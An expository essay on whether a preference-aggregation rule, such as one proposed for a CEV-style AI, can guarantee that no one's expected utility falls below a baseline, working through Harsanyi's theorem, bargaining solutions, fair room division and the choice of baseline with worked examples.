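# Can a rule for combining preferences guarantee that no one's expected utility falls, and how do those who expect to lose resist it?

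## The question and the ideas it rests on

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the preferences of several people and returns one decision, or one lottery over decisions. Majority voting, auctions, and formulas for dividing an estate among heirs who want different things are all aggregation rules. Such a rule can do a lot of good in total and still leave some people worse off than they would have been without it. Those people have a reason to vote against the rule, misreport what they want, or stop the rule from operating at all.

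One response is to build into the rule a guarantee that no one's expected utility will fall below its level at some baseline. Expected utility is the average of a person's utilities over the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability. The baseline is the situation against which gains and losses are measured, usually today's state or whatever would happen if nobody used the rule, though which of the two to use is disputed. Economists call this no-loss guarantee individual rationality, or a participation constraint, because a person it protects has no reason to stay out.

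### The question in its 2013 form

The question came up in 2013 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where Alex Mennen had published a post titled *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Mennen drew on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to conclude that such an AI should follow a weighted-sum rule, which gives each person's utility a fixed weight and picks whatever maximizes the total.

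A commenter asked what would follow from also requiring that the AI "doesn't make anyone worse off in expected utility compared to no FAI". (FAI, or Friendly AI, is an AI that reliably acts in people's interests.) The commenter thought the requirement was reasonable but conflicted with the theorem's assumptions.

Others in the thread did not find the guarantee reasonable at all. One participant was content to leave agents worse off if they wanted to play destructive games with others or had utility functions that left no room for compromise. The commenter replied that the answer depends on what such an AI is for. If it is an act of altruism, its builders may decide whose interests to favour. If it is closer to a bargain or to politics, anyone it makes worse off has an incentive to shut the project down, and builders who want to remove that incentive must ensure that nobody loses. The commenter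 allowed that they could limit the guarantee to people with the power to shut them down, but added that the builders do not get to choose who those people are.

This is an argument from prudence, so it gives the builders a strong reason to protect a powerful person with ugly aims but no reason to protect someone too weak to interfere. Extending the guarantee to everyone requires a further argument, based on fairness or on uncertainty about who will turn out to have power.

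### Paperclips, staples and lotteries

The commenter illustrated the problem with two agents. A gets utility 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. B has the same utility function, but for staples. Splitting the universe evenly between paperclips and staples would not work as a compromise, because it is worth 0 to both agents. Without an AI to decide, they will probably fight for control. Each has a 0.3 chance of winning, which leaves a 0.4 chance that neither gets what it wants.

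To compare the fight with anything else one needs a way to value gambles. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over a set of alternatives. The standard account of how a rational person ranks lotteries comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives it compactly. Person *i* has a utility function U*ᵢ* that assigns a number to every alternative, and *i* prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* exactly when the expected value of U*ᵢ* is bigger under *p*. That expected value is

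EU*ᵢ*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · U*ᵢ*(*x*),

with the sum running over all alternatives *x*. For A the fight is therefore worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and for B it is worth the same. If an AI instead tossed a fair coin and made the whole universe into paperclips or staples accordingly, each of them would expect 0.5.

Utility in this sense is a record of which gambles a person would accept. Mennen warned that twice as much of it need not match anyone's intuition of "twice as much goodness". The scale also has no natural unit, since doubling a utility function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. A sum of utilities across people therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the units, and a different choice of units can change which option has the largest total. The no-loss guarantee doesn't depend on the units. If success counts 10 for B instead of 1, the fight is worth 3 to B and the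 coin toss 5, so the coin toss is still better. The guarantee compares each person's expected utility under the rule only with that same person's expected utility at the baseline, so nobody has to decide how much B's staples matter relative to A's paperclips.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, such as moving from the fight to the coin toss. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. It can be shown on a diagram that plots each outcome as a point, with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other. Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that once people can randomize, the feasible set is the convex hull of those points, meaning the points and everything between them. Here the outcomes are (1, 0) for paperclips, (0, 1) for staples and (0, 0) for anything else,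 so the feasible set is a triangle. The fight is inside it, at (0.3, 0.3). The frontier is the straight edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and each point on that edge is a lottery that yields paperclips with probability *p* and staples with probability 1 − *p*.

On that edge A expects *p* and B expects 1 − *p*, so neither loses compared with the fight as long as *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, inclusive. Paperclips with certainty are also on the frontier, but they lower B's expected utility from 0.3 to 0. In this example, many frontier points satisfy the guarantee, and all of them are lotteries with more than one possible result. This causes the commenter's difficulty, because an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results.

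A and B might not accept every deal in the permitted range. In a March 2013 comment on the post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that he found it hard to see why agents would object to a move to the frontier, so long as they did not lose by it. But he added that if a trade gave a paperclip-making AI a whole star's worth of paperclips for every one small, happy sentient being on his own side, he would want to refuse on grounds of fairness, even if the trade left him better off. A no-loss guarantee removes the motive to resist that comes from expecting a loss, but it doesn't remove the resentment of someone who gains a little while another party gains enormously. Such unequal gains might matter at *p* = 0.7, where B gets exactly what the fight would have given and A gets more than double.

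### Three tests that can disagree

"No one loses", "efficient" and "the gains outweigh the losses" are three separate tests, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom must choose among the five options below, and each person's utility is the amount of money, in thousands, that an option leaves them with.

| Option | Rosa | Sam | Tom | Total | No one below baseline? | On the Pareto frontier? | Passes Kaldor-Hicks? |
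|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | yes, trivially | no | n/a |
| Small reform | 12 | 11 | 10 | 33 | yes | no | yes |
| Shared reform | 13 | 12 | 11 | 36 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lopsided reform | 30 | 12 | 5 | 47 | no | yes | yes |
| Takeover | 2 | 5 | 20 | 27 | no | yes | no |

The small reform satisfies the guarantee but is still wasteful, because the shared reform would be better for all three. A rule that always returned the baseline would also satisfy the guarantee, without making anyone better off. The guarantee is therefore only of interest when combined with a requirement that the rule produce some gains.

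The takeover fails in the opposite way. It leaves two of the three people far worse off than before, yet it is on the frontier because every alternative would make Tom worse off. In the first example, guaranteed paperclips are also on the frontier. Pareto efficiency rules out one kind of waste, but it doesn't determine who gets what or whether they would have been better off if the baseline had been kept.

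The last column applies the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. An option passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Under the lopsided reform, Rosa gains 20, Sam gains 2 and Tom loses 5. Rosa could give Tom 6, leaving the three with 24, 12 and 11, all above the baseline. The reform therefore passes, even if Rosa keeps the money and Tom ends up with 5. The takeover fails because Tom's gain of 10 is less than the 13 that Rosa and Sam lose between them.

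The surplus is the largest total gain over the baseline, measured in money, that any available decision offers. Here it is 17, from the lopsided reform. Cost-benefit analysis is used to find options of that kind, but Tom has a reason to resist this one if he isn't paid. His incentive to block it depends on the 5 that he will have, and the fact that Rosa could have paid him doesn't weaken it. If she does pay, the transfer (a payment between participants that accompanies a decision) turns the lopsided reform into a new option that satisfies the guarantee. The new option also removes the shared reform from the frontier, since Rosa gets 24 instead of the 13 she would get under the shared reform, while Sam and Tom get the same under both.

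That repair works only if the winner can give the loser something the loser wants, and A and B have nothing like that to give each other. If the universe becomes paperclips, nothing A can give is worth anything to B, so only a chance of staples can compensate B for losing its chance of winning the fight.

One of Mennen's axioms is easily confused with the no-loss guarantee. It requires the AI to prefer one choice to another if every person does. The axiom doesn't settle the choice between the baseline and the lopsided reform, because Tom disagrees with the other two. An AI that satisfied it could therefore impose the reform on him, which the guarantee would forbid. The axiom also excludes the small reform whenever the shared one is available, although the guarantee allows it.

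### When the person looks matters

Whether someone is worse off in expected utility depends on what information the expectation is based on. Economists distinguish three stages. At the ex ante stage, no one yet knows their own preferences or position. At the interim stage, each person knows only their own. At the ex post stage, everything is known.

Now suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom own neighbouring land and are considering a canal. The baseline is no canal, worth 0 to each. They know that the canal would cross one owner's land, and that owner would lose 3. Another would get the harbour and gain 14, and the third would get only a share of the costs and lose 2. At first, all six ways of assigning these positions are equally likely. Then each owner privately learns whether the canal would cross their own land, and Rosa learns that it would cross hers. After the canal is dug, they learn that Sam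 has the harbour.

| | Ex ante | Interim | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sam | +3 | +6 | +14 |
| Tom | +3 | +6 | −2 |

Ex ante each owner expects (14 − 2 − 3)/3 = 3, so all of them would sign. At the interim stage Sam and Tom know that they are not in the worst position, and each expects (14 − 2)/2 = 6. Rosa knows that she will lose 3, so she refuses. A person's type is what that person privately knows at this stage, in Rosa's case that the canal crosses her land. If each owner has a veto, the power to keep the baseline in place whatever the others want, the canal will not be built, even though it would bring the three of them 9 in total. If the canal were built, Tom would also regret it ex post, when he learned that he had lost 2, although he had no reason to object at the interim stage.

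The three versions of the guarantee are ordered by strength. If no one can lose in any final situation, no one can lose on average over the situations still possible given what they know. If that holds for every type, it also holds on average over types. The canal example shows that neither implication holds in reverse.

Much of the 2013 argument was about which stage counts, though the participants did not use these words. One of them suggested that an AI may leave some people worse off as long as nobody can predict who they will be, since everyone can then gain in expectation. The original commenter agreed, provided that people could not predict this even if they knew every detail of how the AI works. Otherwise, each person's obvious strategy is to study the design and try to shut the project down if they learn they would lose. In the canal example, this means hiring a surveyor before signing.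 An ex ante guarantee satisfies people only while they don't know whether they will lose, and people with something at stake have good reason to find out. The commenter concluded that it would be simpler to explicitly design the AI not to make certain people worse off.

The meaning of "efficient" also depends on timing. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency. These differ in when people's welfare is evaluated and in whether they include incentive constraints, which arise because people reveal private information only when it suits them. In one of their examples, everyone may reject a decision rule that is efficient given those constraints. They called a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and proved that some rules are both efficient and durable.

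The timing problem also arises in the paperclips example, even though A and B have no private information. Before the coin toss, each expects 0.5, well above the 0.3 they would expect from a fight. Once the coin has landed on paperclips, B expects 0. If the AI has not yet acted, B would do better to fight, with a 0.3 chance of winning.

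## Why a fixed weighted sum cannot give the guarantee

### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for choosing by a weighted sum rests on a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived from three premises:

1. Every individual maximizes expected utility.
2. The group, meaning whoever or whatever decides on everyone's behalf, maximizes expected utility too.
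3. The group respects unanimity: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Maximizing expected utility means having preferences over lotteries that meet four conditions, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles a comparison. The fourth condition, independence, clashes with the no-loss guarantee. It means that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when the same chance of some third lottery is mixed into both.

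From these premises it follows that there are fixed numbers *w* such that the group's utility function *W* is

*W*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

for every outcome *x*. Nothing in the premises determines how large the weights are, and in the 1955 version some of them may be zero or negative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger form of unanimity, under which the group must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for no one. That makes every weight positive.

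Why a sum, though, and not a product or something more complicated? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50 percent chance of her apple either way, and Bob has the same chance of his strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well:

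½*W*(both) + ½*W*(neither) = ½*W*(only Ann) + ½*W*(only Bob).

If we set *W*(neither) at 0 and double both sides, *W*(both) equals *W*(only Ann) plus *W*(only Bob). Unanimity then ties each term to one person's utility. Suppose Ann would swap her apple for a 60 percent chance of a banana, her favourite fruit, and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the group must accept the same exchange rate, so it values giving Ann an apple at 60 percent of the value of giving her a banana. Her weight is the value the group places on giving her the banana.

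This argument works only if some outcome gives both people what they like. Harsanyi's proof also relied on the assumption that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another, which he made explicit only in 1992. The assumption fails for A and B, the paperclip and staple agents, because no universe can satisfy both.

The theorem still holds without the assumption. The proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) represents each person's utilities as a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and adds a row of ones on top. For paperclips, staples and anything else, A's row is (1, 0, 0) and B's is (0, 1, 0). Weighted sums of these rows and (1, 1, 1) can produce any three numbers, so whatever utilities the group assigns to the three outcomes, they equal a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities plus a constant. Unanimity is needed here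 only to make the weights positive. It matters more when the rows can't produce every list of numbers. Some outcomes are then redundant, meaning that everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, only one of which contains the redundant outcome. Unanimity requires the group to be indifferent too, which fixes its utility for that outcome.

So weakening unanimity doesn't let A and B avoid a weighted sum, and it doesn't help much in other cases either. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the group overrule a unanimous preference as long as the loss, measured on the group's utility scale, is at most some number ε. The group's utility function then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

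### Why the group cannot prefer the coin toss

For A and B, the guarantee allows only lotteries in which *p*, the probability of paperclips, is between 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted sum at *p* is

*w*_A · *p* + *w*_B · (1 − *p*) = *w*_B + (*w*_A − *w*_B) · *p*.

If A's weight is even slightly larger than B's, the weighted sum keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, certain paperclips score 0.51 and a fair coin toss scores 0.50, so an AI that maximizes the sum makes paperclips. B then gets 0, but could have expected 0.3 from fighting.

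With equal weights, the total is 1 at every *p*, so the AI is indifferent among certain paperclips, certain staples and every lottery between them. It might choose an acceptable lottery, but nothing in its utility function makes it do so. If tossing the coin lowered its utility by a trillionth of a unit, it would skip the toss. No choice of weights makes it strictly prefer an acceptable lottery to both of the certain outcomes.

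A short proof by Peitler and Schlag shows that the obstacle is the independence axiom. Suppose the group strictly prefers the coin toss to getting paperclips for certain. Getting paperclips for certain is the same as tossing a coin with paperclips on both sides. The two tosses give the same result on heads and differ only on tails, where one yields staples and the other paperclips. By independence, the group can prefer the original toss only if it prefers staples to paperclips. But it also prefers the toss to getting staples for certain, which by the same reasoning implies that it prefers paperclips to staples, a contradiction.

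Breaking the axiom in this way also raises a practical worry. Once the coin has landed on paperclips, the group is certain to get paperclips, and it prefers a coin toss to that. It would want to toss again, and would even pay a little to do so, no matter how many times it had already tossed the coin.

### Diamond's objection and the replies to it

The economist Peter Diamond accepted the independence axiom for individuals but not for a society. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, he considered a society of two people that is indifferent between a result that favours one of them and the same result with their places swapped. If the society maximizes expected utility, it must also be indifferent between giving one person the good result outright and tossing a fair coin for it. Diamond thought the coin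 toss was strictly better, because it is fair to the person who would otherwise have no chance.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism from Diamond to the economist Amartya Sen, who elaborated on it in 1970, and cites Harsanyi's 1975 response. Harsanyi argued that social choice is not exempt from the rules of rational choice, and that people who decide on behalf of others should, if anything, meet a higher standard of consistency than in their private affairs.

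The philosopher John Broome developed another reply, which keeps independence but describes the outcomes more finely. It treats "paperclips after a fair toss" and "paperclips by decree" as different outcomes, so the group can value the fair one more. If a fair procedure adds 0.1 to the group's utility, the toss scores 1.1 and either decree scores 1, which breaks no axiom of expected utility. For A and B, however, valuing the fair outcome more conflicts with unanimity. A cares only about paperclips and B only about staples, so both are indifferent between paperclips after a toss and paperclips by decree, and the group must be indifferent too. The reply works if people themselves want fairness, but otherwise it gives the group a preference that none of its members share.

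In 1989 the economist Mark Machina addressed the problem of the repeated toss with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than simply give it to one of them. When the loser says that she must still prefer a toss, she answers that the child has already had a chance. Because her preference depends on what happened earlier, she doesn't toss again. She is no longer an expected-utility maximizer in Harsanyi's sense, but nobody can make her pay for one toss after another.

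I find Machina's answer the most useful of these for the no-loss guarantee, because only his lets the group want the toss for its effect on people's chances without having to toss again after seeing the result.

Harsanyi's argument concerns whether it is rational for a group to prefer the toss. It gives B no reason to accept an outcome that is certain to be paperclips when B could fight instead.

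Diamond's fairness can also conflict with the guarantee. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning the fight and B a 0.2 chance, a fair toss would leave A worse off than fighting.

### When some weights do work

The clash is sharpest when the frontier is straight. Suppose instead that it is the curve *x*² + *y*² = 1, where *x* is A's expected utility and *y* is B's. A weighted-sum agent then has a single best point, which we find by scaling the pair of weights until it lies on the curve. Equal weights lead to about (0.71, 0.71), and weights of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B lead to (0.8, 0.6).

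| Weights for A and B | Point chosen | Baseline (0.3, 0.3) | Baseline (0.8, 0.3) | Baseline (0.3, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | (0.71, 0.71) | no one loses | A loses | B loses |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | no one loses | no one loses | B loses |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | no one loses | A loses | no one loses |

At the baseline (0.8, 0.3), the guarantee holds if B's weight is between 0.31 and 0.75 times A's. At (0.3, 0.8), A's weight has to be between 0.31 and 0.75 times B's. No pair of weights meets both conditions, so whoever sets the weights has to know the baseline first.

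The weights that protect everyone also depend on the available options. Among the reforms open to Rosa, Sam and Tom, equal weights select the lopsided one (30, 12, 5) over the shared one (13, 12, 11), and Tom loses. Weights of 1, 3 and 3 give the shared reform 82 points and the lopsided one 81, and the other options score less, so no one loses. But if the lopsided reform brought Rosa 32 instead of 30, it would score 83 and Tom would lose again, even though nothing about him or his baseline had changed.

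When there are finitely many outcomes and people can randomize among them, the frontier is made of flat pieces that meet at corners, and each corner is a single outcome rather than a lottery. Unless there is a tie, a weighted-sum agent always chooses a corner, so fixed weights can deliver the guarantee only if some single outcome leaves everyone at or above the baseline. The shared reform is such an outcome, but A and B have none.

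*A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post that restates a theorem by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, says that if people can randomize, every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. A straight line can touch the feasible set at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights. So any acceptable deal is optimal for some weights. But a commenter on the post objected that this holds for one feasible set at a time. A procedure that always returns an efficient deal may need different weights for each set of options, and then no single weighted sum reproduces it. Also, on a straight frontier the slope gives equal weights at every point, and equal weights give an acceptable lottery the same score as getting paperclips for certain.

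### Tossing a coin to decide which agent to build

A and B can avoid the difficulty by randomizing before they build an AI. They agree on a value of *p*, say 0.5, and toss a coin. On heads they build an AI that gives A the larger weight, and on tails one that gives B the larger weight. Each AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a strict preference for what it does, and before the toss A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5. A participant in the 2013 discussion recalled proposing this by email in January 2011. The method works for any point on the frontier, since every such point is a corner or a mixture of corners.

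The commenter who raised the original problem accepted that the procedure works but found it unsatisfying, because A and B have to pick the lottery themselves and the AI then carries out one branch of it without embodying what they jointly wanted. The commenter argued that preferences that can only be implemented by choosing an AI at random are not those of an expected-utility maximizer. Someone replied by asking what it means for two agents to "jointly have" preferences.

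The objection matters little for the guarantee itself, since B's expected utility before the toss is the same whether or not the AI embodies a joint preference. It matters more if circumstances change. Suppose the AI on the heads branch gives A all the weight, and later finds a plan that would satisfy both agents with probability 0.99. It turns the plan down because guaranteed paperclips are slightly better for A. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 it would accept, since the plan scores 0.99 and guaranteed paperclips score only 0.51. A and B should therefore choose only slightly tilted weights, although they can't foresee every case in which the tilt will matter.

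The proposal offers no protection after the toss. If the coin lands on heads, B has to let the builders go ahead anyway, so the proposal depends on people keeping their promises.

### Maximizing a sum without letting anyone lose

The guarantee can also be written into the rule as a constraint:

maximize *w*_A · EU_A + *w*_B · EU_B, subject to EU_A ≥ *d*_A and EU_B ≥ *d*_B,

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the expected utilities at the baseline. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, an AI that follows this rule chooses *p* = 0.7. B gets 0.3, exactly what the fight was worth, and A gets the whole gain from avoiding it. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent among all the acceptable lotteries, but it no longer considers certain paperclips.

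On the curved frontier with the baseline (0.8, 0.3), equal weights alone would lead to (0.71, 0.71), where A loses. The constraint moves the choice to (0.8, 0.6), where A breaks even. An agent with no constraint would choose the same point if A's weight were a third larger than B's. On a curved frontier, the constraint therefore acts like extra weight for whoever would otherwise lose, and the amount of extra weight depends on the baseline.

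Peitler and Schlag propose a version that also determines the weights. They discard every option that leaves someone below the baseline, and then maximize

Σ (*vᵢ* − *dᵢ*) / (*αᵢ* − *dᵢ*),

where *vᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and *αᵢ* is the most that *i* could get from any option that remains. Each person's gain thus counts as a fraction of the largest gain that person could have had. The answer depends on what counts as an option. If only certain outcomes count, A and B have nothing left except the fight, since paperclips leave B below 0.3 and staples leave A below it. If lotteries count as options too, everything from *p* = 0.3 to *p* = 0.7 remains, and all of it ties.

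The rule gives up having one ranking of outcomes that holds in every situation. In Peitler and Schlag's terms, it gives up menu independence, the requirement that removing some options never changes how the others compare. The group still maximizes expected utility within the remaining options. But an outcome it would have been willing to choose when B had nothing to lose becomes unavailable as soon as B has a chance of winning a fight.

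### Dividing the gains

A constrained sum can leave one person with the entire gain. Bargaining solutions, which economists developed as accounts of what two parties should or would agree on, share it out. The best known is due to the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It picks the feasible point, with no one below the baseline, that maximizes the product of the gains:

(*x* − *d*_A) · (*y* − *d*_B).

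If either person gains nothing, the product is 0, so a deal that benefits both always beats a deal that benefits only one.

Suppose A's chance of winning the fight is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. On the straight frontier *y* = 1 − *x*, the expression becomes (*x* − 0.5)(0.8 − *x*), which is largest halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with a 0.65 chance of paperclips and a 0.35 chance of staples. In the fight, there was a 0.3 chance that neither side would get what it wants. The lottery divides that chance equally, so each side gains 0.15. A fair coin toss would have left A at 0.5 and given B the whole gain. With the original chances of 0.3 each, the Nash solution is the fair toss.

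Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It uses *α*_A and *α*_B, the most that each person could get without pushing the other below the baseline, and picks the point on the frontier where

(*x* − *d*_A) / (*α*_A − *d*_A) = (*y* − *d*_B) / (*α*_B − *d*_B).

Each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With winning chances of 0.5 and 0.2, A could get at most 0.8 and B at most 0.5. Each could gain at most 0.3, so the solution is again 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B.

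The three rules give different outcomes when the frontier curves unevenly. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a frontier on which one person gets 1 − *a* and the other gets *a* to the power 2/5, for *a* between 0 and 1. Applying the rules to that frontier gives the last column of this table.

| Rule | Straight frontier, baseline (0.3, 0.3) | Straight frontier, baseline (0.5, 0.2) | Uneven curve, baseline (0, 0) |
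|---|---|---|---|
| Peitler and Schlag's sum | tie from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3) | tie from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) | (0.78, 0.54) |
| Nash | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.71, 0.61) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.65, 0.65) |

Under either bargaining solution, the group does not maximize expected utility. Peitler and Schlag prove that no group preference satisfying the axioms is consistent with either solution. Their proof is the coin-toss argument against independence, which applies to any solution that stays on the frontier and treats people equally when their situations are identical.

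To try to get the guarantee from a weighted sum, people could work out the Nash solution, take the weights from the slope of the frontier there, and build an AI that maximizes the resulting sum. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that they would then have already made the decision, and the AI would only repeat the calculation, so they could just as well program the bargaining solution directly. For A and B, the weights also fail to single out the Nash solution, because the slope makes them equal and the options tie.

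The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also depends on options that nobody was going to choose. In the earlier example with winning chances of 0.3 each, it gives both agents 0.5. If every lottery giving B more than 0.5 becomes unavailable, the fair toss is still possible, but B's largest possible gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then moves to about (0.57, 0.43), while the Nash solution stays at (0.5, 0.5).

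The Nash solution favours people who have little to gain from a deal. Another commenter on the post imagined two people who pool their money for a raffle ticket, with a koala, a lemur and a macaw as the prizes. Compared with not buying, one ticket would give the first person a gain of 0.025 and the second a gain of 0.24. Another ticket would give them gains of 0.005 and 0.86. The sum of the gains is much larger for the second ticket, but the product is larger for the first, at 0.0060 against 0.0043. If they have to pick one ticket outright, the Nash solution therefore picks the one that the nearly indifferent person prefers. This person loses the advantage if the prizes also include an ibis that they badly want. Anyone who can pass for indifferent therefore has a reason to hide how much they want the ibis.

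## Worse off than what? Choosing the baseline

The constrained sum and the two bargaining solutions all take the baseline utilities, *d*_A and *d*_B, as given. For A and B, these were their chances of winning the fight. If we measure from the present state of the universe instead, both are 0, because nobody has yet made enough paperclips or staples to satisfy either agent. A universe of paperclips also leaves B at 0, so an AI could give A everything without breaking the guarantee, which it could not do if we measured from the fight.

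The guarantee doesn't determine what is allowed until someone fixes the baseline. The main candidates are the present state, a forecast of what would happen without the rule, a reference lottery that treats everyone alike, and a set of rights.

### Three students and three rooms

Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, show how a reference lottery can serve as the baseline. Three students rent a flat, each pays a third of the rent, and they have to decide who gets which bedroom. How much they value the rooms depends on a small number δ, below ¼. Student 1 values the rooms at 1 − δ, δ and 0, student 2 at 1 − 2δ, 2δ and 0, and student 3 at 0, ½ − δ and ½ + δ. If δ is 1/12 and one unit is £600, the values are:

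| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | £550 | £50 | £0 |
| Student 2 | £500 | £100 | £0 |
| Student 3 | £0 | £250 | £350 |

Students often assign rooms by random priority. They draw lots for the order of choosing, and each takes the room they like best from those left. Here student 3 always ends up with room 3, because the others like it least. Students 1 and 2 both want room 1, and each has an even chance of getting it. The rooms are worth £1,000 in total when student 1 gets it and £900 when student 2 does, so random priority wastes £50 on average.

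An envy-free division avoids the waste. It attaches a payment to each room so that the payments sum to zero and no student prefers another's room and payment. In the version Babaioff and Feige examine, the student who takes room 1 pays £300, and the students who take rooms 2 and 3 receive £150 each.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority (expected) | £300 | £300 | £350 | £950 |
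| Envy-free division | £250 | £250 | £500 | £1,000 |
| Babaioff and Feige's solution | £325 | £325 | £350 | £1,000 |

The total rises by £50, but students 1 and 2 each lose £50. Student 3 gains £150, despite contributing nothing to the increase and getting room 3 either way. For other values of δ, students 1 and 2 each expect ½ from random priority and get ⅓ + δ from the envy-free division, so both lose whenever δ is below 1/6.

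Different envy-free payments wouldn't help with these figures. Student 2 needs £200 on top of room 2 to do as well as under random priority. But if room 2 comes with £200, student 3 will envy it unless room 3 comes with at least £100. Student 1 then has to pay at least £300, which leaves at most £250, less than under random priority.

Babaioff and Feige's repair is a condition they call domination. Let π(*A*) be the probability that the reference lottery picks alternative *A*, *vᵢ*(*A*) the value of *A* to person *i*, *A*\* the alternative with the highest total value, and *pᵢ* the payment that *i* receives, which is negative if *i* pays. Then for every *i*,

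*vᵢ*(*A*\*) + *pᵢ* ≥ Σ π(*A*) · *vᵢ*(*A*).

This is the no-loss guarantee with the lottery as the baseline. In the flat, it means that student 1 pays at most £250 for room 1, student 2 receives at least £200, and student 3 pays nothing.

Domination alone doesn't determine who gets the extra £50. Student 1 could pay student 2 £200 and student 3 the other £50. Babaioff and Feige therefore add an upper limit: no group may end up with more than its favourite alternative would give it without payments. Student 3 can't do better than room 3 and so stays at £350. They then divide the gain as equally as the limits allow, so student 1 pays student 2 £225. Student 3 now envies student 2, since room 2 with £225 would be worth £475 to student 3, but nobody has lost anything.

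As long as people can make payments, domination is always achievable, because the best alternative has a total value at least as high as the expected total value of any lottery. But it is not always possible to respect the upper limit as well. Babaioff and Feige give the example of a project worth −1 to one person and 1 to each of two others, where the baseline is no project, worth 0 to everyone. The two winners could compensate the loser and still have 1 to share. But the loser and either winner together get 0 with or without the project, so the upper limit prevents each such pair from gaining in total. If nobody may lose, everyone must therefore get exactly 0, which leaves no permissible way to distribute the 1.

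All this assumes that the students don't mind risk and that their true values are known. A student who rejects the new scheme doesn't automatically get random priority, because that needs the other students' cooperation. Babaioff and Feige therefore defend domination as a principle of fairness, on which nobody should lose from a change that creates extra welfare. They also mention a practical reason, which is that nobody can force the students to switch, so each may need convincing.

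### The same flat with other baselines

Babaioff and Feige's method accepts any reference point but gives no guidance on which one to use. Three cases show how much the choice matters. In the first, student 2 moved in early and already has room 1, with student 1 in room 2. In the second, the students will lose the flat if they don't agree. In the third, the lease assigns room 1 to student 1 and room 2 to student 2. The efficient allocation puts student 1 in room 1 in all three cases. The last column shows what student 1 can pay student 2 without anyone losing, if student 3 neither pays nor receives anything.

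| Baseline | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Payment from student 1 to student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state: student 2 has room 1 | £50 | £500 | £350 | £400 to £500 |
| Forecast: they lose the flat | £0 | £0 | £0 | up to £550, or up to £100 in the other direction |
| Random priority | £300 | £300 | £350 | £200 to £250 |
| Rights: the lease decides | £550 | £100 | £350 | £0 |

Using the present state as the baseline requires the least guesswork, because one needs to know only what people have now and how much they value it, not how they got it. This baseline favours student 2, who got there first, and anyone else who holds more than they could justify or keep. It is also misleading when the present state won't last. If the lease runs out next month, room 1 is not worth £500 to student 2. Sometimes the designer of a rule can choose the status quo, for example by dividing up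 ownership in advance so that everyone will want to take part.

The baseline in the 2013 question was a forecast, since the question compared the AI with "no FAI". A forecast also best fits the motive for resistance, because people deciding whether to block a rule want to know what will happen if they succeed. But someone has to assign a probability to everything that might happen instead, including each side's chance of winning a conflict, and the people involved may not accept those figures. A forecast favours the stronger side. Under the Nash solution, for example, A got a better chance of paperclips once it was more likely than B to win the fight. Using a forecast also rewards anyone who can make the alternative worse for others.

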